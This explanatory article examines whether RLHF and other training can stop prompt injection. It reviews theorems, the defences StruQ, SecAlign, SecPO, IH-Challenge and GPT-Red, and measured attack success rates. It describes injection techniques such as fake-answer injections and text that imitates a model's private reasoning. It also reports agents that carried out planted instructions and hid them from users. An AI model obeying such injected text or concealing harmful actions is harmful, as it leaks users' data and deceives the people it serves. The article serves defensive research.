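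$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\varepsilon+\log 4\right)$$

sentences.

Suppose that training has reduced the bad component's share to one in 500 million, so that log(1/α) is about 20, and that β is 10. Both values are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. With ε at 0.01, the formula gives 2.6, so an attack of three sentences is enough. Squaring that share, to less than one in 200 quadrillion, raises the number only to five. If the developer samples 1,000 answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the attacker needs less than one extra sentence. A fixed prompt that tells the model to behave helps more, since the attack may have to grow in proportion to the prompt's length.

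If the theorem described real assistants, using RLHF to make bad behavior very unlikely would give almost no protection against an attacker. The theorem depends heavily on its mixture assumption, though. Any distribution can be written as a mixture of two others, but the theorem also requires that the bad component stay bad after every possible prompt, and that the model treat each sentence of the prompt as evidence about which component is producing the text.

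Suppose that before each sentence, a model has a one-in-500-million chance of behaving badly, whatever it has read. No prompt of any length makes the bad behaviour more likely. Such a model would be useless as an assistant, but it shows that a non-zero probability isn't enough by itself, because the prompt must also be able to change that probability.

Training against prompt injection tries to prevent this. Wolf and colleagues treat the prompt as one undifferentiated text, but in the email assistant the hostile sentences come after a tool tag. A model could learn to take a malicious email as evidence about its sender and not about how the assistant will behave. Both components would then give the email roughly the same probability, so the ratio in the formula would stay near one and the odds would barely move. Whether trained models do this is an empirical question that the theorem does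 not settle.

Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, an RLHF-trained model. Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to express a disagreeable character and used it as a stand-in. They then fed the copy's sentences to the original. After about three sentences, the original began to answer like the copy, and a default aligning prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The theory therefore described that model fairly well, at least for expressed attitudes, but the experiment did not involve planted instructions or tools.

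Wolf and colleagues also suggest, as an open conjecture, that RLHF could make matters worse in one respect. It lowers α, but it may make the bad behaviour stand out more sharply from the good, which raises β. In their measurements, β was about five times as large for the RLHF-trained model as for the same model before that training. Suppose, using starting values invented for illustration, that a raw model has a bad component with a share of 2% and a β of 2. The formula then requires five sentences. If RLHF lowers the share to one in 500 million but raises β to 10, the formula requires only three.

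Developers might hope to prevent a jailbreak that asks for a drug recipe by removing the underlying knowledge from the model entirely, which would make α zero. They can't stop an injection that tells an assistant to send email by removing its ability to do so, because the user needs that ability. This difference favours the attacker in injection.

### Theorems from 2025 and 2026

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, reach a conclusion close to that of Pant and colleagues with a shorter argument. They argue that if a system decides which text is a command using only the text and the model's own computation, some untrusted text will pass as a trusted instruction with non-zero probability. Their proof is only a sketch, and it mostly restates the idea that an attacker can imitate whatever features a learned classifier uses. The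 claim is also very weak, because a probability of one in 500 million would satisfy it.

Bhattarai and Vu, however, write that defences based on training can lower attack rates, but that training alone cannot provide a deterministic guarantee. The theorem of Pant and colleagues supports roughly the same conclusion if we set aside the last lines of its proof.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on a different kind of defence, a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. No such wrapper can make every prompt safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and is continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites. For example, if prompts were the numbers from 0 to 1 and only those below 0.5 were safe, the wrapper would have to leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. By continuity, it would also have to leave 0.5 unchanged, even though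 0.5 is unsafe.

The proof is sound, and Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step, has checked it. The basic result guarantees only that a prompt exactly at the threshold gets through. To show that clearly unsafe prompts get through, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that danger rises steeply enough near the threshold. The theorem doesn't apply to a filter that blocks some prompts, because such a filter is not continuous. Bhatt and colleagues list RLHF among the methods their result doesn't rule out.

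Vassilev (2025), who works at the US standards agency NIST, makes a broader claim in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. The paper adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that any set of guardrails, on any architecture, will miss some adversarial prompts. If the argument worked, neither training nor a change of architecture could block every adversarial prompt.

Vassilev's proof doesn't establish that training must fail. Gödel showed that any suitable fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev constructs one such statement, which says that every program capable of printing a certain prompt is longer than some number *n*. A guardrail can block the prompt without proving this. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop every attack, even though the same truths would remain unprovable.

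*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) looks for weaknesses in the transformer's components. It treats the input as a set of vectors that can change by tiny amounts, and asks whether some small change moves the model from refusing towards answering while it still recognises the request as harmful. Several parts of the network contribute to this shift, including normalisation, which rescales the hidden states, and the connections that carry each layer's input past it. Under the paper's assumptions, each contribution is non-zero for almost all inputs in the region studied unless an exact condition holds. To remove the weakness, the attention and feed-forward layers would have to cancel these contributions exactly while still letting the model answer harmless requests.

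This theorem comes closer than the others to locating the problem in the transformer itself, but Chen and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off between safety and usefulness as conditional. A non-zero effect may be far too small to change a decision. An attacker who writes an email can't adjust its vectors freely, because each token's vector has to come from the embedding table. The theorem is also about jailbreaks, not prompt injection.

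### What the proofs rule out

If eliminating prompt injection means having a guarantee like that of a parameterised query, then both Pant and colleagues and Bhattarai and Vu have a good case, because success on training examples does not certify a model's behaviour on every possible input. Some trained model may still be immune, but a security engineer who needs the guarantee can't rely on that possibility. Bhatt and colleagues' result also concerns guarantees, but only for wrappers. If Vassilev's argument had worked, it would have ruled out a guarantee for any design.

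These theorems leave largely open whether training can achieve elimination in the weaker sense, where adaptive attackers almost never succeed. Pant and colleagues don't derive an attack success rate, and Chen and colleagues show that certain small changes have an effect, but not how large the changes must be for an attack to succeed. Wolf and colleagues come closest to addressing the question because they calculate how long an attack needs to be. Under their assumptions, a few sentences would often be enough. The 6,000 unsuccessful emails in the public challenge that Willison reported don't refute this result, because the participants had no bad component from which to draw their sentences. But the failed emails give some reason to doubt that the assumptions hold for text under a tool tag in recent models.

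The remaining standard is that the risk be low enough for a particular use. A theorem about the model alone can't establish whether a system meets this standard, because the risk also depends on what the assistant can access. Pant and colleagues themselves advise organisations to assume that some injections will succeed, combine several imperfect defences, and limit what a hijacked model can access.

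## How are models trained to ignore injected instructions?

How often attacks succeed against a trained model depends on what its developers trained it to do, and ordinary RLHF includes almost nothing about prompt injection. Since 2024, developers have therefore built training methods that target it directly. Several of these use the mathematics of RLHF without the human feedback, so whether any amount of RLHF can help depends partly on whether these methods count as RLHF.

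### What ordinary RLHF rewards

During RLHF, developers look for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the expected reward. Here *x* is a prompt from the training set *D*, *y* is an answer that the policy writes, and *r* is the reward model's score for it. The second term is the penalty for drifting away from $\pi_0$, the model before RLHF. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x))$ over the policy's answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and λ is the penalty per unit of drift. Without the penalty, the policy could learn to write strange answers that the reward model scores too highly. The ideal solution described earlier, in which $e^{r/\lambda}$ multiplies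 each answer's old probability, maximises this expression.

Both terms are averages over *D*. In ordinary RLHF, *D* consists mostly of requests to an assistant, and raters seldom see an email containing someone else's instructions. The objective therefore has almost no direct effect on how the model handles such an email. Raters also keep rewarding answers that follow the instructions in the text given to the model. A model that has learned to do this well may also follow instructions in text under the tool tag.

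In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) tested two small assistants, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct, that had already been aligned in the usual way. Simple handwritten injections worked more than half the time. Injections optimised by computer against each model worked 89% and 97% of the time. The team concluded that alignment to other human preferences can't defend against injection "at all". That is a little stronger than the test supports, because it didn't compare the assistants before and after alignment, but the alignment clearly wasn't enough.

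Ordinary training may still help slightly by accident. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that assistants in chat logs and records of agents at work nearly always follow the text under the system tag. Models trained on such data pick up some tendency to give system and user text more weight than tool output.

### The pull between obedience and resistance

For a while, models seemed to become more vulnerable to injection as they got better at following instructions. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reported in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that this happened in some cases. They also warned against calling a model secure when it is just not capable enough to carry out the attacker's request.

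Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found the same pattern in three Llama models before any training against injection. The model that was best at following instructions had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark in the comparison. The evidence is limited to three models, and the team had to assume that Meta had trained them in similar ways. Training against injection then lowered the rates for all three. The trend is best read as a description of past models, whose developers rewarded following instructions but did little to make the models distinguish between sources of instructions.

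A developer could stop injection by teaching a model never to act on anything it reads in an email, but the model would then not help a user who asks it to "do what my accountant's message says." Each of the methods below can still fail by obeying the attacker or by ignoring the user.

### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank its instructions by source. They made training examples both for lower-ranking instructions that fit the higher-ranking ones and for those that don't.

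"The Instruction Hierarchy" (Wallace et al., 2024) trains models differently depending on whether an instruction fits with higher-ranked ones. For instructions that fit, it splits a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces at different ranks and trains the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For instructions that don't fit, it trains the model to answer as if it had never seen them. For example, if a user tries to turn a translation service into something else, the model should translate the user's message.

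They treated every instruction in a web page or other tool output as one to ignore. To create training examples, they took records of a model browsing the web and had a second model insert instructions into the search results. They had trained this second model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for confusing the first. The target answer was the one in the original record.

The team then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data with supervised learning, in which a model imitates target answers, and with RLHF. On every main test, the new model resisted attacks better than one trained similarly without the hierarchy data, by as much as 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the team had left out of training, including injections through tools other than the browser. Simply explaining the hierarchy in the system message worked much less well.

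The model became more likely to refuse harmless prompts that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected more data to fix this, but thought their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks. Their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the RLHF stage from the effect of the supervised stage, so it is weak evidence about RLHF in particular.

### StruQ: two channels and supervised examples

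Two months earlier, a Berkeley group had published a simpler method in *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024). They attributed models' vulnerability to prompt injection to standard instruction tuning, the supervised stage that teaches a model to act on requests, because it trains the model to follow instructions wherever they appear. They proposed a version of this tuning with one slot for the trusted instruction and another for data.

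The first part of StruQ is ordinary software that marks the prompt and the data with reserved tokens and deletes any imitations of those markers from the data. It repeats the deletion until none remain, because removing one imitation can join the text on either side into another.

The second part is the training. Half of the examples are clean. In a quarter, the data slot also contains an instruction taken from some other example. In the last quarter, the data slot contains a fake answer followed by a new instruction, to make it look as if the assistant has finished its job and the user has moved on. (Examples with no data stay as they are.) In every case, the target $y_w$ is the answer to the trusted instruction alone, and the loss is

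$$L_{\text{StruQ}}=-\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$$

Minimising this loss makes the target answer more likely. On two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama and Mistral, StruQ cut the success rate of every handwritten attack tested to 2% or less, with little or no loss of general usefulness. Attacks refined by another language model still worked 9% of the time on Llama and 36% on Mistral. Attacks that used the model's own gradients to compute a string of gibberish succeeded more than half the time on both.

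### SecAlign: a good answer and a bad one

SecAlign addresses a weakness in StruQ's training loss, which rewards the right answer but doesn't penalize the wrong one. An image classifier has only a few possible outputs, so making one more likely makes the others less likely. But a language model has so many possible answers that raising the probability of a good summary may barely lower the probability of the answer the attacker wants.

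SecAlign therefore trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For the email assistant, the prompt $x$ would contain the user's request for a summary and, in the data slot, the emails with the planted instruction. The preferred answer $y_w$ is the summary, and the rejected answer $y_l$ is a call to the email tool that sends the user's letters to the other side. The developer can generate $y_w$ by running the assistant on the same emails without the planted instruction, and $y_l$ by giving the assistant that instruction as if the user had asked for it.

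The loss comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers often use in place of full RLHF:

$$L_{\text{SecAlign}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start of training, π and π₀ are the same model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose that later the summary is as likely as before, but the email to the other side is nearly 500 million times less likely, so the logarithm of its probability has fallen by 20. With λ at 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the bracket is 2 and the loss falls to 0.13. If the logarithm falls by another 20, the loss is 0.02. As the loss shrinks, each training step changes the weights less.

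In the team's runs on Llama 7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the rejected answers to about −140, and SecAlign lowered it to about −300. These figures offer limited reassurance because they apply only to those particular texts, and an attack would still succeed if the assistant sent the letters with a different covering sentence. The training has to generalise from the rejected text to other responses with the same effect, and only testing the model with attacks can show how well it does so.

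SecAlign resisted attacks much better than StruQ. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, it cut the success rate of the strongest optimised attack tested from 97% to 8%, compared with 45% for StruQ. On Mistral 7B Instruct, SecAlign cut the rate to 1%. Yet its training pairs contained no optimised attacks, emails or tools. The planted instructions were ordinary requests drawn at random from a public dataset, so a question about dinosaurs might turn up in a programming task.

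### Meta-SecAlign

SecAlign always put the injected instruction at the end of the data during training. When the researchers moved to larger models, they found that the trained model tended to ignore whatever instruction came last, even the user's. Meta-SecAlign instead puts about half of the injected instructions at the beginning, so the model can't identify them by position.

The second change was to the source of the answers in each pair. SecAlign took them from an old dataset, whereas Meta-SecAlign has the model write both answers itself before training, as described for the email assistant. When the team instead used answers from GPT-5, a stronger model, attacks succeeded 36.2% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 4.0% with the model's own answers. Chen and colleagues think that training on another model's answers partly teaches the model a new style, when the training should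 go toward security.

On Llama 3.3 70B, Meta-SecAlign reduced attack success on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks that use tools, from 14.7% to 1.9%. The share of legitimate tasks the model completed rose from 59.8% to 84.5%, though the team couldn't fully explain the rise and it did not appear in the other models. The largest loss on any of the eight measures of usefulness was 2.7 percentage points. As with SecAlign, the training data contained no tool use, so the model was applying something it had learned about the data slot from much simpler tasks. However, the AgentDojo attacks were static, and Meta-SecAlign later did badly against adaptive ones.

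### A starting model that obeys the attacker

One explanation for that failure is the drift penalty. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that the penalty makes sense when the starting model is mostly sound and developers want to adjust its behavior without harming its abilities. But when a prompt contains a planted instruction, developers want the model to move away from its starting behavior.

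The ideal solution of the RLHF objective shows how much this could matter. Suppose the untrained assistant sends the letters 99 times out of 100 when it reads the planted instruction, and sending them earns a reward 10λ lower than writing the summary. Training divides the odds by about 22,000, which leaves roughly one chance in 220. Now suppose the penalty instead measures drift from the untrained assistant's behaviour on the same emails *without* the planted instruction, where it would send the letters one time in a million. The same difference in reward then leaves about one chance in 22 billion.

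SecPO makes this substitution. If $x^{\circ}$ is the prompt without the planted instruction, the new loss is

$$L_{\text{SecPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x^{\circ})}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x^{\circ})}\right)$$

Developers can always compute this, because they planted the instruction themselves and still have the clean version.

SecAlign's penalty restricts the model less than the arithmetic suggests. Its labels always mark the summary as the better answer, so its loss keeps pushing the model in the right direction, though more and more weakly. Chen and colleagues show that for any one pair of answers, the SecAlign and SecPO losses push the weights in the same direction and differ only in strength. SecPO pushes harder on pairs where the planted instruction had swayed the starting model most. For example, if the instruction had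 shifted the log-odds by 100, SecPO would be pushing about 55 times as hard as SecAlign once the bracket in SecAlign's loss reached 4. In otherwise identical runs, SecAlign's loss lowered the log-probability of the bad answers to about −400, while SecPO lowered it to about −700.

Other groups have changed the pairs or the ranks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks and makes the loss depend on how serious a violation is. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) starts with two conflicting instructions for processing a text, each with a short Python program that carries it out. Running the programs produces the two answers for the pair, so no person or model has to write them.

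*SecOPD* (2026) uses on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers during training and a teacher corrects them token by token. On the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, this cut the success rate of one strong adaptive attack to 9.0%, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign.

### Training against an attacker that learns

StruQ and SecAlign train on planted instructions that follow a few fixed patterns. Adversarial training, which researchers first developed for image classifiers, has a more demanding goal:

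$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\Big[\max_{x\in C(\hat x)}L(\theta,x)\Big]$$

For each clean prompt $\hat x$, the inner part finds the worst attack in the set *C* of attacks the attacker could mount. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on that attack. Nobody can check every possible email to find the worst one, so in practice another model searches for it.

In adversarial reinforcement learning, an attacker model earns a reward whenever a defender model carries out a planted instruction. The defender earns a reward only if it both resists the attack and finishes the user's task, so refusing everything earns it nothing. As the defender improves, old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find new ones.

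In 2025, Shi and colleagues at Google ran automated attacks continuously against successive versions of Gemini. In their main test, an attack counted as successful only if Gemini produced a function call containing the user's private information, which the attacker didn't know in advance. They also fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on adversarial data and saw no noticeable loss of ability on other tasks. They still considered such training insufficient by itself, because no developer can list every possible attack. By the end of that year, OpenAI was training its own attacker to test the Atlas browser agent, and that attacker found the resignation-letter exploit.

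*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) returns to OpenAI's instruction hierarchy and uses reinforcement learning to train models to follow it. Each task has a high-ranking instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short Python program that checks the answer. For example, the high-ranking instruction might be a system message never to reveal a certain PIN, and the program checks whether the PIN appears in the answer. A fixed attacker model without safety training fills the slot. It tries a message on the current version of the model being trained and revises it based on the result, repeating this until its budget runs out. The model being trained then learns from the final version of the message.

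The team chose simple tasks so that a failure would reflect confusion about which instruction takes priority rather than the difficulty of the task. They graded the answers with programs because models in training often learn to exploit a grader's mistakes. They also included tasks in which the password isn't secret and refusal counts as failure, to discourage models from refusing whenever a password comes up.

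After this training, GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its science and mathematics scores held steady. But its win rate in chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and its score for how well its style suits users fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Rewarding a model for security is different from rewarding it for pleasing people, so the added resistance may have caused these small drops, but they could also have another cause.

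Guo and colleagues state the hierarchy as a formal rule. Let *B* be the set of answers that satisfy the higher-ranking instructions and *C* the set that satisfies a lower-ranking one. The model should choose an answer in both *B* and *C*, and ignore the lower-ranking instruction only if there is no such answer. This works well when a user asks for the secret PIN, but read literally, it fails for the email assistant, because an answer that both writes the summary and sends the letters satisfies the user and the attacker. The 2024 version avoided this problem by requiring the model to ignore all instructions in tool output, whether or not they conflicted with other instructions.

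### GPT-Red

OpenAI's largest effort of this kind is an attacker model. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's training as the largest safety training run published so far. The run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model.

Each round starts with a normal training task for an agent, such as answering a question from the user's email. The software pauses the agent just before it reads a tool's output and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the agent to leak an API key. The attacker may edit only that output. It can test drafts on the agent and revise them based on the agent's responses before submitting a final version. If the attack breaks the rules, the attacker earns no reward. Otherwise, the agent resumes the task, and the software scores both models and updates their weights.

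The team found that attackers trained against a single defender tended to settle on one narrow type of attack, so they trained GPT-Red against many defenders at once. In a smaller experiment, defenders became more robust when they trained against attackers that were also learning than when they trained against attackers whose weights stayed fixed. Early in training, attackers wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later they found subtler methods, including text that imitates the defender's private reasoning so that the defender mistakes the attacker's plan for its own.

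OpenAI has trained each main model since GPT-5.2 against attacks from GPT-Red or its precursors. In a test on scenarios outside that training, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues still write that robustness "remains far from solved".

Few groups outside the large companies could afford such a run. SecPO replaces the learning attacker with an off-the-shelf model that proposes eight injections at a time over 30 rounds, while another model scores the results. For every training example, the defender learns from the best of these 240 attempts. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors, and SecPO then reused the same attacks to train Qwen3.6. With up to 800 tries per task, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 8.8% of a sample of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. Training on the stronger attacks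 lowered attack success rates even with the old loss, and the new loss lowered them further.

### Which of these methods are RLHF?

Few of the methods aimed at injection are RLHF in the strict sense, which requires human raters, a reward model and reinforcement learning.

| Method | What determines the better answer | How the weights change | Strictly RLHF? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy (2024) | Model-generated examples and human feedback | Supervised learning and RLHF | In part |
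| StruQ | The answer to the trusted instruction | Supervised learning | No |
| SecAlign, Meta-SecAlign, SecPO | A rule that prefers the answer to the trusted instruction | Preference optimisation | No |
| IH-Challenge | Python programs | Reinforcement learning | No |
| GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6 | Automatic checks | Reinforcement learning | No |

Under certain conditions, minimising SecAlign's loss is equivalent to maximising the RLHF objective, but SecAlign uses neither human raters nor reinforcement learning. The team didn't need raters because once a developer has planted an instruction in an email, a simple rule can determine which of two answers obeyed it. Raters are more useful for comparing qualities that take judgement, such as politeness.

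The claim that "no amount of RLHF will fix this" is probably true if RLHF means people rating ordinary conversations, but that is because the training data contain no injected instructions, not because of the transformer. Developers could show raters emails with planted instructions, and the raters would presumably choose a summary of the email over a response that obeys the instructions, much as SecAlign's rule does. If the claim is that no training of any kind will be enough, it has to hold for every method in the table. The architectural argument does apply to all of them, since none changes the network's structure. But the poor record of chat models that had only ordinary RLHF is not much evidence for this broader claim.

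Human feedback may still be useful for cases that simple rules can't decide. Guo and colleagues deliberately left out tasks that a program couldn't grade, and SecAlign's planted instructions are always unrelated to what the user wanted. Instructions in real emails can be harder to classify. With a message like the one telling a tenant to reply by Friday, somebody has to decide whether replying would help the user or carry out an attack.

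## How far has training lowered attack success?

Training has greatly lowered the success rates of attacks that developers can test for. In one automated test on coding tasks, planted instructions worked in 7.03% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and in 0.56% against its successor, Claude Opus 5. OpenAI measured an even steeper drop from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 in its own test. But each figure depends heavily on who was attacking and on whether there were any defenses besides the model itself.

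### 272,000 attempts by human attackers

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a public competition in which 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts succeeded.

Every scenario began with a prepared conversation in which a user gave an agent an ordinary task. The attacker wrote part of what the agent would read next. In one scenario, the user asked about urgent emails, and the attacker wrote the body of a marketing email to try to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model also judged whether the agent's final answer revealed the attack,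 and if it did, the attack didn't count as a success.

The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini in all 37.

The concealment rule excludes cases where the agent took the harmful action but didn't hide it, so these rates understate how often the agents obeyed. Those cases still matter, because if the email assistant sends the lawyer's letters to the other side, admitting it doesn't undo the leak. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. The more robust models, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took it in 1% to 3% of attempts.

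The competition also favoured attackers by letting them read the whole conversation and telling them which action they had to trigger, whereas the other party in the contract dispute would have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound. This is fair with respect to the attackers' knowledge, but not their skill, because the average includes beginners as well as experts. Wallace and colleagues later tested GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, on a copy of the competition. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers.

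General ability doesn't explain the gap between models. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and found only a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score about 85%, yet attacks on Gemini worked almost twice as often (8.5% against 4.8%). Models from the same company tended to have similar success rates, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's resisted attacks much better than most others. The team thinks each company's training methods matter more than general ability.

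The companies differ in more than their training, so this comparison is not a controlled experiment. Still, a seventeenfold spread among large language models would be hard to explain if training made no difference. Training against injection doesn't guarantee a good result, though. The 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model had that training, but it was one of the open-weight models (those anyone can download), which as a group did worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

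For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of successful attacks. Part of this increase probably came from people reusing tricks that worked, because the organisers removed exact copies but not reworded versions. The models also stayed the same while people attacked them, so we can't infer from this how fast people would keep finding weaknesses if a developer trained against each one.

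The team also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, which presented the injected text as the control panel of a simulated world, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect the weakness lies in something these models share, such as how developers train them to follow instructions. If training is the cause, better training could fix much of the weakness. Some developers may already have done this, since only 2.5% of the whole collection worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL.

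### The model alone and the model with detectors

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) is especially useful because it reports many results both with and without safeguards around the model. One safeguard is a set of probes that inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. Another, called auto mode, combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Neither involves training the model to resist injection, so only the results without safeguards measure what such training has achieved.

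Each cell in the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. All figures are for models that reason privately before acting.

| Test | Opus 4.8, bare | Opus 5, bare | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 (probes) |
| Computer use, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 (probes) |
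| Browser, 10 attempts per scenario | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 (auto mode) |

Attack success against the model alone fell by a factor of 8 to 13, depending on the test. This is the card's strongest evidence that a developer can make a model much harder to inject without adding external safeguards.

Opus 5 achieved its perfect browser score only with auto mode on. Without it, the model obeyed the planted instruction in 3.70% of attempts. Auto mode also helps models that do badly without it, cutting the rate from 31.5% to 0.08% for Opus 4.8 and from 29.7% to zero for Mythos 5, another of Anthropic's strongest models. A score of zero with auto mode on is therefore almost no evidence of how well the company trained the underlying model.

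These tests are harder than a fixed list of old attacks. For the coding and computer-use tests, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice. Shade had practised on the coding scenarios against earlier models and on the computer-use test cases directly. Professional testers supplied the browser attacks. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know their target system and risk detection with every attempt. When it published these figures, however, the company was still setting up its live bug bounty for Opus 5, in which outsiders attack the model directly.

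Anthropic also ran a benchmark of 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked on several models. Gray Swan had collected them in a newer set of 28 scenarios. Without added safeguards, Opus 5 gave an attacker a 0.2% chance of success on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, allowed 20.0% within 15, even though Anthropic tested it through a public interface that may have included safeguards. The attacks in this benchmark are unusually good, but the test is static because nobody rewrote them to suit Opus 5.

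Later models have continued the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, reports that Mythos 5.1 is the company's most robust model so far on the Gray Swan benchmark.

A low attack success rate in one setting doesn't reliably carry over to another. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, but in the browser test, attacks on the bare model succeeded almost 30% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on the July benchmark (5.9% within 15 attempts, against 2.6%) but far better in the browser test, at 0.93%. One might expect these results if resistance comes largely from training on particular kinds of material, and less from a general ability to track who wrote each piece of text.

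### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6

OpenAI relies heavily on GPT-Red for its internal tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. The older figure matches the 3.77% attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The attack success rate therefore fell about eighteenfold in one generation, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

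Astra also resisted 99.99% of attacks on the instruction hierarchy, in which the user tries to override the operator. The figure has little bearing on the email assistant, because there the user is the victim.

Some coverage pairs that 99.99% with 97.13% for indirect injection, but the second figure is for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that also scored 99.99% on the hierarchy test. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) takes the 97.13% from another blog's analysis of OpenAI's card. The figure needs some caution because the same analysis gives 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the three. That would make it slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Luna, at 97.06%, yet OpenAI describes both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as substantial improvements on their predecessors, so either the test changed or one of the numbers is wrong.

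The programme's effect is clearest on attacks in which the injected text imitates the model's own private reasoning, the most successful strategy in the Gray Swan competition. Wallace and colleagues report that an early version of GPT-Red found a form of this attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. It worked less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained against such attackers.

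OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training, which weakens it as a test because a model may get very good at resisting one attacker's habits. On OpenAI's indirect test, GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, with 2.94% of attacks succeeding against 3.77%. But Luna did much worse on the Gray Swan benchmark, where attackers broke it within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time, compared with 20.0% for Sol.

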